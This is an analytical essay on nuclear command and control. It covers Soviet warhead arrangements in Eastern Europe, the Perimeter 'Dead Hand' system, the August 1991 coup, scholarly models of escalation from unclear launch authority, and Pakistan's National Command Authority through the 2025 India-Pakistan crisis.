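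Secret agreements determined where Soviet warheads would be stored in Eastern Europe. Agreements with East Germany from the early 1960s covered about 16 storage sites. Czechoslovakia had no Soviet troops, so agreements in August 1961 and February 1962 let Moscow send warheads there in an emergency. A treaty in December 1965 provided for permanent storage at three sites in the west of the country. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, signed a similar agreement with the Hungarian leader, János Kádár, which almost no other Hungarian official knew about. Poland followed in early 1967. A senior East European officer later said that nobody from his side could enter the bunkers, and that even Soviet officials needed a direct reason to be there.

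In January 1965 Romania and Czechoslovakia asked Moscow for a say in the use of nuclear weapons on East European soil, and they asked again in 1966 with Hungarian support. Moscow refused each time, and its exercises continued to include simulated nuclear strikes that only Soviet commanders could authorise.

Romania had already taken a more drastic step. In October 1963 its foreign minister, Corneliu Mănescu, told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Romania would stay neutral in any war that grew out of an act like the Cuban deployment. He wanted to be sure the United States would not strike Romania in the mistaken belief that it was fighting on the Soviet side. The Romanians later said there were no nuclear weapons in their country and invited the Americans to check. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American ambassador who heard of the conversation from Rusk, published the story alongside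 Kramer's article. Romania's leaders evidently feared that an attacker would not distinguish between the government that controlled the weapons and its allies.

Kramer argues that the Cuban missile crisis greatly sped up a trend toward this system that had already begun. Castro had urged a nuclear strike, Pliyev had asked for looser rules, and an officer had shot down the U-2 against orders, all of which gave Moscow reasons not to share control. Kramer adds that an East European government's actions in a crisis might have convinced NATO that a nuclear attack was coming, and NATO might then have struck first. He thinks that without the Cuban crisis, Moscow might have accepted a two-key system like NATO's, because Khrushchev had considered giving Castro command over tactical nuclear weapons.

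That last step is speculative, as nobody can show what Moscow would have done without the crisis. The first agreement with Czechoslovakia came more than a year before the crisis, and the most important documents were still closed in Moscow, so Kramer calls his conclusions tentative. The history of Soviet locks also gives him some support. Before Cuba, Soviet leaders thought it enough to store warheads apart from their missiles. They began to fit electronic locks to strategic missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. Cuba may have prompted the change, although better technology could also explain the timing.

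### The General Staff

In the Soviet Union, the General Staff, the highest military body, held the launch codes. It could send them to the crews or launch land-based missiles from its own command centres, bypassing the crews, according to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*. A crew's refusal to fire would have done little to stop a remote launch.

The leader could not simply order a strike either. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter on the Soviet and Russian arsenals, reconstructs a procedure in which the leader first had to issue a "preliminary command" that connected the whole command network. The launch order could go out only after the early-warning system had also produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, officers at the General Staff's command post would have had to create that signal by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the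 defence minister. The Soviet leader therefore had less personal power over nuclear weapons than an American president. The chapter's description relies on a few published works, prominently Blair's, so it does not independently confirm his account.

### How Perimeter worked

Under such a centralised system, one strike on Moscow could kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. The United States dealt with the same danger by delegating launch authority in advance. According to Blair, this authority survived in some form under every president from Eisenhower to Reagan, and a general on a command aircraft that was always in the air could order a nuclear attack if the conditions were met. He reports that Bill Clinton quietly withdrew these permissions around 1993. Blair (2014) writes that this kind of delegation was unacceptable in Soviet political culture. Soviet engineers instead designed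 Perimeter, also known as the "Dead Hand".

Combining the main accounts gives the following sequence.

1. The leader activates the system in a crisis or on warning of an attack, and gives permission to retaliate if contact is lost. The General Staff sends the command post part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Witnesses mention light, seismic shock, radiation and air pressure.
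3. Other equipment checks whether the command post can still reach the leadership and the General Staff.
4. If the system is on, explosions have occurred and the lines are dead, a small duty crew in a bunker may launch the command rockets.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their own crews.

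In an interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman described the duty crew as three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow. The fourth step of their checklist contained the three conditions. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* adds that the system would shut itself down if the lines to the General Staff still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack. If the lines went dead, the decision might fall to a minister sent to the bunker for the crisis or to a 25-year-old junior officer.

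By these accounts, Perimeter was a form of predelegation, but the duty crew had less to decide than American commanders did under the 1968 version of "Furtherance". The crew did not have to identify the attacker or choose targets, and machines supplied most of their evidence. They could apparently still decline to launch, though no published account explains what would have happened if only one officer had refused.

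The Soviet military tested the rockets on 13 November 1984. Blair learned how the test worked from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff began by sending a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. As the rocket flew, it relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and headed for a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

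### Was there always a human decision?

Soviet officials contradicted one another on whether Perimeter could launch without the duty crew. Several of them spoke to John Hines, an analyst for a Pentagon contractor, in the early 1990s. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told him in December 1992 that the sensors would set off the rockets and that nobody had to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he said it was off and would be turned on only in a crisis. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

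Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said nine months later that he and his staff had designed that trigger and that it "was never realized". His superiors approved it, but the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, turned it down. According to Surikov's account in Hines and colleagues, Akhromeyev did so on Korobushin's advice.

| Witness | What he said about an automatic launch | How much weight it deserves |
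|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | In place, but switched on only in a crisis | He had run missile control systems, but Surikov says he helped to stop the trigger |
| Surikov | Designed, approved by some officials, then rejected | He worked on the design and admitted that his side had lost the argument |
| General Andrian Danilevich | Explored, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable | He agrees with Surikov about the outcome |
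| Blair's Russian sources | Automatic apart from mechanical steps by a small team | They knew the system, but the account leaves the team's freedom to refuse unclear |

Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other interviewees sided with Korobushin, but leave open whether the Soviet Union deployed the automatic version. The 1984 test cannot settle the question, because the General Staff started the exercise and no nuclear explosion set off the sensors. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* concludes that the Soviet Union never deployed the automatic version, because its leaders feared they might be unable to stop the sequence once it had begun. Surikov's testimony makes this conclusion more likely, since he had little reason to invent the rejection of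 his own design.

### A brake on haste that nobody knew about

A Soviet leader warned of incoming missiles in the early 1980s risked dying before he could respond if he waited, and starting a nuclear war over a false alarm if he fired. With Perimeter, he could activate the system and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. If no explosions followed, nothing would be launched. In a *Wired* article quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two Soviet specialists, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said the system's purpose was to let leaders wait, and Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads".

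The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) goes further, using notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet commission on military industry since the 1960s. According to Khromov, Moscow planned to wait for the first nuclear explosions on its soil before ordering retaliation, because the early-warning system left only enough time before impact to prepare. If he was right, a false alarm alone could not have led to a Soviet launch, and the system could probably have absorbed an accidental attack by a few missiles.

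Korobushin, by contrast, told Hines and colleagues that the main aim of the plans had been to fire as soon as the other side's launches were detected. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Both men were well informed, but at least one of their accounts must be incomplete. Perimeter gave a leader a good reason to delay firing, but the evidence does not show that he would have had to wait.

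Activating the system also created a risk of accidental launch. Blair thought this risk was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. A single nuclear accident near Moscow that cut communications with the General Staff might have met every condition on the duty crew's checklist.

Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders while it was secret, but as a deterrent it had the same flaw as Eisenhower's secret instructions, because the other side did not know about it. Daniel Ellsberg made this point about both countries. GPAX's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, which condenses his book, says that open American discussion of decapitation led Moscow to build the "Dead Hand", which Moscow then hid even though it should have discouraged such an attack. Korobushin described the system to Hines a year after the Soviet Union dissolved, and Blair made it public in October 1993. Until then, American planners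 who believed that a strike on Moscow would paralyse the Soviet arsenal had no public evidence to the contrary.

### The coup of August 1991

The Soviet system had elaborate rules for what to do if the leader died, but not if he was held captive. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house in Crimea. The next day the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, announced that he had taken over because Gorbachev was ill. The plotters, who included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, were in effect claiming that Gorbachev's authority had passed to Yanayev.

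Three people had terminals for the communications system that carried nuclear orders, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*: the leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Gorbachev could not use his for about three days, and Yazov, the defence minister, had another. Gorbachev's isolation and Yazov's role are not disputed, but it is less certain what happened to Gorbachev's device, a briefcase that officers carried for him. The accounts come mostly from later recollections, and they differ on when it stopped working and when the officers took it back to Moscow.

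Losing the briefcase would not have disabled the arsenal, because the General Staff held the codes. Its officers might have had to decide whether Yanayev was the lawful commander-in-chief while the defence minister told them he was. Requiring two people to agree on a first strike would have given little protection if both belonged to the plot. Perimeter was less of a danger because there had been no nuclear explosions and there is no sign that Gorbachev had activated the system, although his isolation might have counted as a loss of contact with the leader.

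During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the hotline still ran to Moscow, but Gorbachev, whom Washington recognised as the Soviet president, was in Crimea with his telephones cut off. The coup collapsed on 21 August, and no evidence suggests that anyone prepared a launch.

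## How scholars explain escalation from unclear authority

No Cold War episode ended in a nuclear attack, so there is no case in which confusion over authority caused one. Scholars have had to start from steps that did happen and ask what else would have had to happen for an attack to follow. They were slow to take up the question. Steinbruner (1978), in *National Security and the Concept of Strategic Stability*, objected that analysts judged the nuclear balance largely by the vulnerability of the weapons themselves, especially land-based missiles. This left out command and communications, which he thought might be the most sensitive part of the balance, since a country's missiles could survive an attack that left nobody able to order their launch.

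### A local shot read as a leader's decision

The simplest path to escalation begins when a local commander fires without an order. The other government assumes that the leader ordered the shot as a deliberate escalation, and retaliates. The leader, who ordered nothing, takes the retaliation for an unprovoked attack and strikes back. Many of Kennedy's advisers wrongly concluded that Khrushchev had ordered the U-2 shot down over Cuba, but Kennedy did not retaliate.

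The political scientist Robert Jervis offered a general reason for this mistake in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Governments tend to see an opponent's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. Officials know about the muddle in their own ministries, but when they look at the other side they see only the results.

How badly this misleads them depends on how often forces fire without the leader's order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance the enemy leader has chosen to escalate. If the leader has, there is an 80% chance of a shot. The table applies these figures to 1,000 imaginary crises.

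| | Unordered shots have a 2% chance | Unordered shots have a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Crises in which the leader has chosen escalation | 200 | 200 |
| Shots in those crises | 160 | 160 |
| Crises in which the leader has not | 800 | 800 |
| Shots in those crises | 16 | 160 |
| Chance, after a shot, that the leader has chosen escalation | 91% | 50% |

The observer sees the same shot in both columns. At 2%, the shot is almost proof of a deliberate attack, while at 20% it leaves open whether the attack was deliberate, and there is a strong case for asking the other leader before retaliating. An observer who assumes 2% when the true figure is 20% will be far too confident that the attack was deliberate.

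A government that expects unauthorized shots may also make the opposite mistake and excuse an ordered attack as the work of a rogue officer. A leader who knows this could order a strike and blame a subordinate.

### An attacker who thinks only about the leader

A government can also misjudge the risk of a nuclear reply before anyone has fired. It may decide that an attack is safe because the enemy leader seems cautious, without knowing that local commanders have nuclear weapons and could use them. If it then attacks, a commander could fire a weapon that the leader might never have released. McNamara came to believe that an invasion of Cuba would have gone this way.

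Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, uses a general theory of why wars start to explain the danger of hidden capabilities. Two governments can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, as long as they roughly agree on how a war would go. If one hides part of its strength, their expectations differ more and fewer settlements are acceptable to both. Lindsay applies this to secret cyber operations against nuclear command, which a state cannot reveal without letting the victim repair the weakness. Secretly delegating authority to use nuclear weapons should have a similar effect, because an attacker would underestimate the risk when bargaining.

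Even an attacker who knows about the local commanders, and correctly judges that each is unlikely to fire, may badly underestimate the chance that at least one will. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten commanders each have a 5% chance of firing during an invasion and that their decisions are independent. The chance that none of them fires is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one does.

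The commanders' decisions would probably not be independent, since they would be under the same bombardment and might lose contact with their superiors at the same moment. If all ten would fire in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of any shot falls to 5%, but if one commander fired, all ten would.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, there is one chance in ten that all the commanders lose contact. Each then has a 32% chance of firing, compared with 2% if contact holds, so every commander's overall chance is still 5%. The overall chance of at least one shot is 26%, which is lower than the earlier 40%, but it rises to 98% if contact fails. An attacker who bombs the communications causes that loss of contact. Commanders may also influence one another, because an officer who sees a nuclear explosion nearby may think that the order has gone out and that he missed it.

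The number of people who can fire also affects how an observer should interpret a shot. If ten commanders each have an independent 2% chance of firing without orders, the chance of at least one unordered shot is 18%. After a shot, an observer who thinks only one officer can fire will estimate a 91% chance that the leader chose to escalate, when the estimate should be about 52%.

### Commanders who must fire or lose their weapons

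A commander who asks for instructions as an enemy force approaches, and gets none, may decide to use his nuclear weapons rather than let the enemy destroy or capture them. Peter Feaver described a related pressure on states called time-urgency, which Arceneaux summarises as the degree to which a state believes its arsenal must be ready for rapid use. It is strongest in a country with few weapons, little territory to retreat into and a nuclear-armed enemy. Feaver expected such countries to give their commanders more freedom.

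Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because a threatened leader can also negotiate, surrender, strike back with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or hide mobile missiles. A nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate would invite the destruction the leader was trying to avoid. They also doubt that a leader would have time to launch before the attack arrived. If radar picks up a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, the defenders have six minutes to identify it, reach their leader, get a decision, send the order and launch.

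This argument is good for leaders but weaker for officers in the field. An artillery commander cannot negotiate for his country or send its submarines to sea, and he may think he is saving his unit, not starting a nuclear war. If he already has permission to fire, he can skip most of the steps that use up the six minutes. Kroenig and Massa accept that predelegation could make a launch physically possible in that time, though they write that no nuclear state has such a plan. They also find it plausible that alerts and delegation raise the risk of an accident.

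A commander facing a "use or lose" choice has a third option, which is to disable the weapons himself. Kennedy gave the Jupiter custodians an order of this kind in 1962, to stop anyone from firing without his approval. Disabling them works only if the commander has the equipment, the time and a clear instruction that losing the weapons is acceptable.

### Preparations that look like an attack

Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) describes how two nuclear forces on alert can react to each other. Each side's sensors pick up the other's precautions, and each side responds with more of its own, much as the European armies mobilised against one another in 1914. Meanwhile, both sides are removing the peacetime safeguards on their weapons. Bracken thought of the president less as a trigger than as a safety catch that keeps many other triggers from firing. An attack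 on the president might therefore lead to the weapons' use instead of preventing it.

Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, explains why a frightened government would take such a risk. Dispersing missiles protects them only if somebody besides the leader can launch them. Otherwise an enemy could disarm the whole force by killing the leader. A government that doubts its own communications therefore has a reason to disperse the ability to launch along with the missiles. Combining this argument with Arceneaux's account of crises gives the following chain.

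1. A government fears that an attack will kill its leaders or cut their communications.
2. It mounts warheads on missiles, disperses them and gives commanders the means to fire.
3. The other side detects the movement but cannot tell whether it is defensive.
4. The other side attacks the weapons before they are ready.
5. Commanders whose weapons survive use them.

Both governments could believe throughout that they were defending themselves. The fourth step is the least certain, because a government would strike another country's nuclear weapons only if it were almost sure that war was coming anyway and hoped to destroy most of them. In October 1973 both superpowers raised the readiness of their forces and neither attacked, so the early steps have happened without leading to the later ones, though the two were not already at war with each other.

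Blair examined the American side of the problem in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), which traced three decades of attempts to protect the command system and found it still vulnerable. A vulnerable command system gives an enemy a reason to strike first and its owner a reason to launch before the system fails. Thirty-five years later, Blair still wanted the United States to give up first use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning. He also wanted a command system that could survive an attack, so that no president would have to decide in a hurry.

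### Conventional attacks that cut leaders off from their forces

In 1981 John Steinbruner estimated that fewer than 100 well-aimed nuclear weapons could leave American commanders without central control, though some commanders could still have retaliated on their own. Barry Posen asked whether a conventional war might produce a similar danger. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) studied NATO's plans for the seas north of Norway. American forces hunting Soviet submarines there would have threatened those carrying the Soviet Union's retaliatory missiles, whether or not Washington intended to. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) treats such pressure as a normal part of conventional war.

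Specialists now call the problem entanglement. In a study for Carnegie, an American research institute, Russian and Chinese teams distinguish several forms of it. Some missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Nuclear and conventional forces may share bases and support. Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces and the systems that command them.

*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton 2018) concentrates on satellites, radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional war. An enemy trying to win a conventional war may attack them and damage nuclear command in the process. Acton calls this an incidental attack and describes three ways it could lead to escalation.

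| Mechanism | Acton's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted warning | Russia attacks American early-warning systems because they help to shoot down its conventional missiles. Washington thinks Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike. |
| Damage-limitation window | China degrades the sensors the United States needs to find mobile missiles. Washington fears that it will soon be unable to limit the damage of a nuclear war. |
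| Crisis instability | The United States hits a dual-use command system in China or Russia. The target thinks its nuclear deterrent is next and disperses its missiles, which Washington may take for aggression. |

None of these requires doubt about who may order a launch, but an attack on communications can change who is in charge. Eisenhower's instructions gave certain commanders the right to act when they could not reach the president. An enemy who destroyed a transmitter to confuse a conventional army could have unknowingly met one of the conditions for nuclear use.

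Press thinks modern American tactics make such escalation more likely. Nearly every major American operation since 1991 has begun with strikes on radars, communications and leaders. Against a nuclear power, the same opening could amount to decapitation, even if Washington did not intend it. Command systems also have few critical points. Press estimates that the United States has a few dozen, while an attack on its missiles, bombers and submarine bases would involve about 500 targets. An attack that only delays orders can look to the victim like the start of an attempt to disarm it.

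Kroenig and Massa answer that countries have used and threatened dual-capable weapons for decades without a nuclear response, citing the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is another example. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) notes that Russia has launched attacks from places where it keeps nuclear weapons. These examples are strong evidence that entanglement does not lead quickly or automatically to nuclear war, but weaker evidence about Acton's main case, because none of Kroenig and Massa's three included a sustained campaign against a nuclear-armed state's command network.

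The two sides also agree in part. Kroenig and Massa argue mostly against the idea that a leader would respond with an immediate nuclear attack. Acton considers such an attack possible but thinks nuclear threats, dispersal or further conventional strikes are more likely. Their dispute is about what would happen after those steps, and there is no case to settle it.

Changes in technology and doctrine could increase or reduce the danger. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that if the United States deployed long-range conventional gliding weapons, Russian early-warning satellites would become useful for tracking them, and so worth attacking in a conventional war. If China adopted a policy of launching under attack, its leaders would be more alarmed by the loss of its warning radars. The easiest remedy Acton proposes is to make officers and officials aware that an attack on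 a dual-use system may have a purely conventional purpose. They would then be less likely to jump from 20% to 91%, as in the earlier example.

### When uncertainty deters

Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist, thought leaders could use some of this danger to make their threats believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat could destroy the leader's own country. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance". The leader takes steps that could lead to war even if nobody wants one, and the opponent can reduce the risk by backing down. Giving nuclear weapons to front-line commanders is one way to do this. Arceneaux found that states facing a stronger neighbour reason the same way. They delegate to show that even a small conventional attack could turn nuclear,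 as France did with its First Army.

The threat works only if the opponent knows about it, so the delegation cannot be secret. The risk also has to depend on what the opponent does. Lindsay observes that if weapons might fire even when nobody has crossed a red line, an opponent has little reason to respect the line.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker values a piece of territory at 10 points and a nuclear war at minus 200. If attacking brings a 6% risk of nuclear war and restraint brings none, the attack is worth minus 2.6 points on average, so the attacker does better by not attacking. But if the defender's control over its weapons is so poor that the risk is 6% either way, restraint is worth minus 12 points, and attacking, still worth minus 2.6, becomes the better choice.

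Schelling's threat also works only if the leader can lower the risk again when the opponent gives in. If commanders received the means to fire because communications were failing, the leader may be unable to take those means back. The opponent could accept every demand and still suffer a nuclear attack from a unit that had not heard about the concession.

Kroenig and Massa also see a deterrent benefit in entanglement. China has many missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an enemy has more targets to find and can be less confident of destroying the nuclear ones. This argument is reasonable for the decision to strike first, but uncertainty that deters an attack becomes harmful once somebody has fired, because the victim then needs to know who gave the order.

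### Can small arsenals be controlled simply?

In the 1990s political scientists argued over whether new nuclear states would repeat the dangers of the Cold War. Kenneth Waltz had started the argument in 1981 with a paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. He argued that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, because even a small chance of retaliation deters an attack. He concluded that a country needs only a few weapons that can survive an attack, and has no reason to keep them ready to fire immediately.

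Jordan Seng argued in 1997 that the American system of command and control, with its thousands of weapons and long chains of command, was a poor guide to what would happen in smaller states. In his view, a country with a handful of weapons can hide them, so it does not have to launch them quickly or delegate authority in advance. It also needs few custodians, and the leader can choose them personally.

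Feaver replied in the same issue of *Security Studies* that small states still face the always/never dilemma. Seng's argument also makes it easy to overlook that the hiding places hardest for an enemy to find may be hard for the leader to reach in a war, which would again be a reason to delegate authority over the weapons.

Scott Sagan made the broadest reply to Waltz, who had treated each state as a single decision-maker. Sagan looked instead at the organisations that handle the weapons. He argued that armed forces follow routines, protect their independence and tend to prefer offensive plans, and that they may conceal their mistakes from political leaders. Extra safety devices can interact in ways nobody expected. A new nuclear state may also have a weak civilian government, little money for safeguards and a programme so secret that few people can criticise it.

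Arceneaux's later research does not fully support either camp. India fits Seng's picture well. Its weapons pass through four stages of readiness, from arming to release to the military, and each requires approval from the prime minister's office. India has kept this system despite bordering two nuclear powers, a position in which Feaver's time-urgency factor would favor more delegation. Feaver had also suggested that states with stable relations between soldiers and politicians would delegate more than unstable ones, but Pakistan, where those relations are unstable, plans to delegate earlier than India, where they are stable.

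But India's arsenal may not stay simple to control. India is introducing missiles that sit in sealed canisters with their warheads already mounted, and its submarines rely on such missiles entirely. As India keeps fewer warheads apart from their missiles, it will have to depend more on locks and rules to protect the arsenal. Seng was right that a small force can be easy to control, but a country's efforts to make that force more likely to survive can make control harder.

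### What near misses can prove

The optimists' best evidence is that no unauthorised nuclear attack has ever taken place, but this puts only a loose limit on the risk. If the chance had been 3.6% in every year since 1945, there would still have been about one chance in twenty of reaching 2026 without such an attack. Most of the danger lies in crises, and there have been few of those. If there have been ten serious crises, a 26% chance of an attack in each would also have left about one chance in twenty of avoiding one altogether. These percentages are upper limits, not estimates. The true figures could be tiny, but the absence of an attack cannot show how far below these limits they are.

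In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan studied failures that stopped short of disaster. One began on a night in October 1962, when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence of a military base and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

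Such a case proves that a particular step can happen but does not show how likely the remaining steps were. The pilots at Volk Field would still have had to take off, find an aircraft and decide to fire at it. An optimist can fairly say that somebody stopped them, as somebody has in every such case.

However, it matters what prevented escalation. The special officer on the submarine B-130 was a planned safeguard, and he did his job. At Volk Field the planned safeguards had failed, and an officer improvised. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was partly due to chance. Cases like these should raise estimates of the risk, because nobody can count on the same luck next time. The number of known cases is a poor guide to the true number, since the organisations involved had reasons to keep quiet and most of the available records are American.

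### Arceneaux on the timing of delegation

Arceneaux sorts control systems by when leaders delegate because he thinks delegating early in a crisis is especially dangerous. It alarms the enemy and suddenly gives influence over decisions to military officers, whose operations may diverge from national policy. Both sides also have little reliable information at that point. A state can then come close to nuclear war even if its opponent has approached a red line but not crossed it.

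Arceneaux has tested a theory that a state's pattern of control over nuclear weapons depends on whether it has a much stronger neighbour, whether its rulers face threats at home and how independent its armed forces are. The theory correctly classifies nine of ten cases, or eight of nine without North Korea, about which little is known. Interviews with Indian and Pakistani officials support the more detailed case studies. This is good evidence about the origins of control systems, but it does not show whether early delegation makes escalation more likely. Testing that would require comparing many crises under different systems, and there have not been enough crises to do so.

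The case of the Alaskan fighters in 1962 supports part of the argument, because the alert gave their pilots the ability to fire just when they were most likely to misread what they saw.

Britain is harder to explain if timing accounts for most of the danger. Since 1969 its submarine crews have had everything they need to launch, in peacetime as well as in a crisis, yet none is known to have come close to an unauthorised launch. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders what to do if they lose contact with the government, and each submarine carries the letter in a safe. The missiles have no coded locks. Britain turned down American ones, preferring to rely on the navy's professionalism and the need for several people to cooperate in a launch.

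Like the crews of British missile submarines, the crew of B-59 had their weapon before the crisis reached its height, but they came much closer to using it. This was mainly because they were exhausted, had lost contact with Moscow and thought they were under attack. No British missile submarine crew has been through anything comparable. Having a weapon early lets a crew fire it when a crisis begins, but timing is only one of the things that affect whether they do.

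## Pakistan, North Korea and Russia since 1999

On 4 July 1999, while Indian and Pakistani troops were fighting near Kargil in Kashmir, President Bill Clinton asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, whether he knew that his own army was preparing its nuclear missiles. Bruce Riedel, the White House official who took notes, wrote in *American Diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2002) that Sharif seemed taken aback and answered only that India was probably doing the same. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who overthrew Sharif three months later, denied in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were even ready for use that summer. If Riedel's account is correct, Pakistan's head of government may not have known what his army was doing with the weapons.

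### Pakistan's National Command Authority

Musharraf's government set up a National Command Authority in February 2000. The prime minister chairs it, and its members are senior civilians and military officers. According to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Authority is responsible for nuclear policy and for any decision to use the weapons. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, plans operations, manages storage, controls every movement of the nuclear forces and passes the Authority's decisions on to them. A general runs the division, so soldiers have custody of the weapons and most of the capability to use them, even though the authority to order their use belongs to a committee chaired by a civilian.

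The Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, puts the most strain on this arrangement. Pakistan built it to counter "cold start", an alleged Indian plan for a quick invasion too small to provoke a nuclear reply. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the Authority, said in 2015 that Pakistan expected eight or nine Indian brigades, or 32,000 to 36,000 troops, to attack within two to four days. He believed tactical nuclear weapons had "blocked the avenues" for such an operation.

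Critics reply that such a short-range missile has to be close to the fighting, where its crew could lose contact with headquarters or see Indian tanks approaching. If an Indian column advanced a hypothetical 20 kilometres a day, it would cover the Nasr's full range in just over three days. Before then, Pakistan would have to assemble the warheads, take them to the launchers, reach a decision and transmit it. A government that feared running out of time would have good reason to give commanders the weapons, and perhaps permission to fire them, at the start of the crisis. Arceneaux expects Pakistan to delegate early for similar reasons.

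Pakistani officials describe a much more cautious system. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of the country's National Defense Complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan keeps each warhead in three or four parts, each at a different location, and assembles it only "at the eleventh hour". That would be strong protection in peacetime, but it would also make Pakistan more likely to move the parts early in a crisis, because there might be little time to bring them together. In May 2024, Kidwai referred to an "operationally ready" capability, which is hard to reconcile with Mund's description unless assembly is very quick.

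Pakistan could send assembled weapons forward and keep back the codes, so the Nasr does not make early predelegation unavoidable. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that Pakistani warheads have permissive action links and that two or three people must act together to enable a launch. Holding the code in Rawalpindi would stop a frightened battery commander from firing, but it would also leave him unable to fire if India cut his communications. The Nasr makes it likely that front-line units would receive weapons early, but that does not establish when they would receive the codes or permission to fire.

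American officials have disagreed over the years about how worrying this is. According to Kristensen and colleagues, they were once confident in Pakistan's nuclear security but grew concerned, partly because Pakistan introduced tactical weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to remove the weapons if Pakistan lost control of them. In 2018 the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that security was improving. Its 2025 assessment mentioned battlefield nuclear weapons but not the risk of escalation. An American plan to seize the weapons could give Pakistan a reason to scatter them, which would make them harder to control.

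### The meeting that may not have happened

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it called terrorist infrastructure across the border. The fighting grew to include missiles, drones and artillery, and by 10 May India had hit several Pakistani air bases. That day news agencies reported that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority.

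In February 2019, Pakistan had set a precedent for reading such a meeting as a nuclear threat. It convened the Authority during a crisis with India, and a senior official said, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means and what it constitutes." Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that the two countries had come close to nuclear war. In 2025, however, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, went on television to play the meeting down. He called it "a very distant possibility" and then said it had never taken place.

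The Pakistani scholar Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, accepts that Pakistan did not convene the Authority and sees this as deliberate restraint, which kept the crisis conventional while making clear that the nuclear deterrent was intact. Kristensen and colleagues are less certain and record both the report of the meeting and Asif's denial. Asif had an obvious reason to calm people down, so his denial does not settle whether the Authority met. Sharif may also have called a meeting and then cancelled it, so the report and the denial could both be roughly true.

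India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said on 12 May that his country would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". He was setting out a general policy and did not tie the phrase to the reported meeting, but it shows how his government wanted Pakistani nuclear signals to be understood. Akhtar objects that the phrase makes Pakistan's deterrent sound illegitimate even when Pakistan is responding to strikes on its own territory. A Pakistani official could therefore cite the fact that no meeting took place as proof of caution, while an Indian official could treat the first report as another bluff that India had been right to ignore. An Indian government that saw it as a bluff might discount a real meeting next time.

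Some of the targets made the signals harder to read. India struck the Nur Khan base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. A former American official told the New York Times that Pakistan could have taken the strike as a warning that India could destroy its nuclear command. Local videos also appeared to show an explosion at the Kirana Hills, long linked to the nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal said his force had not targeted the site and did not know what was there. Kristensen and colleagues suggest the explosion may have been unintentional. If so, an Indian weapon could have landed beside a suspected nuclear store without anyone in Delhi choosing to threaten it.

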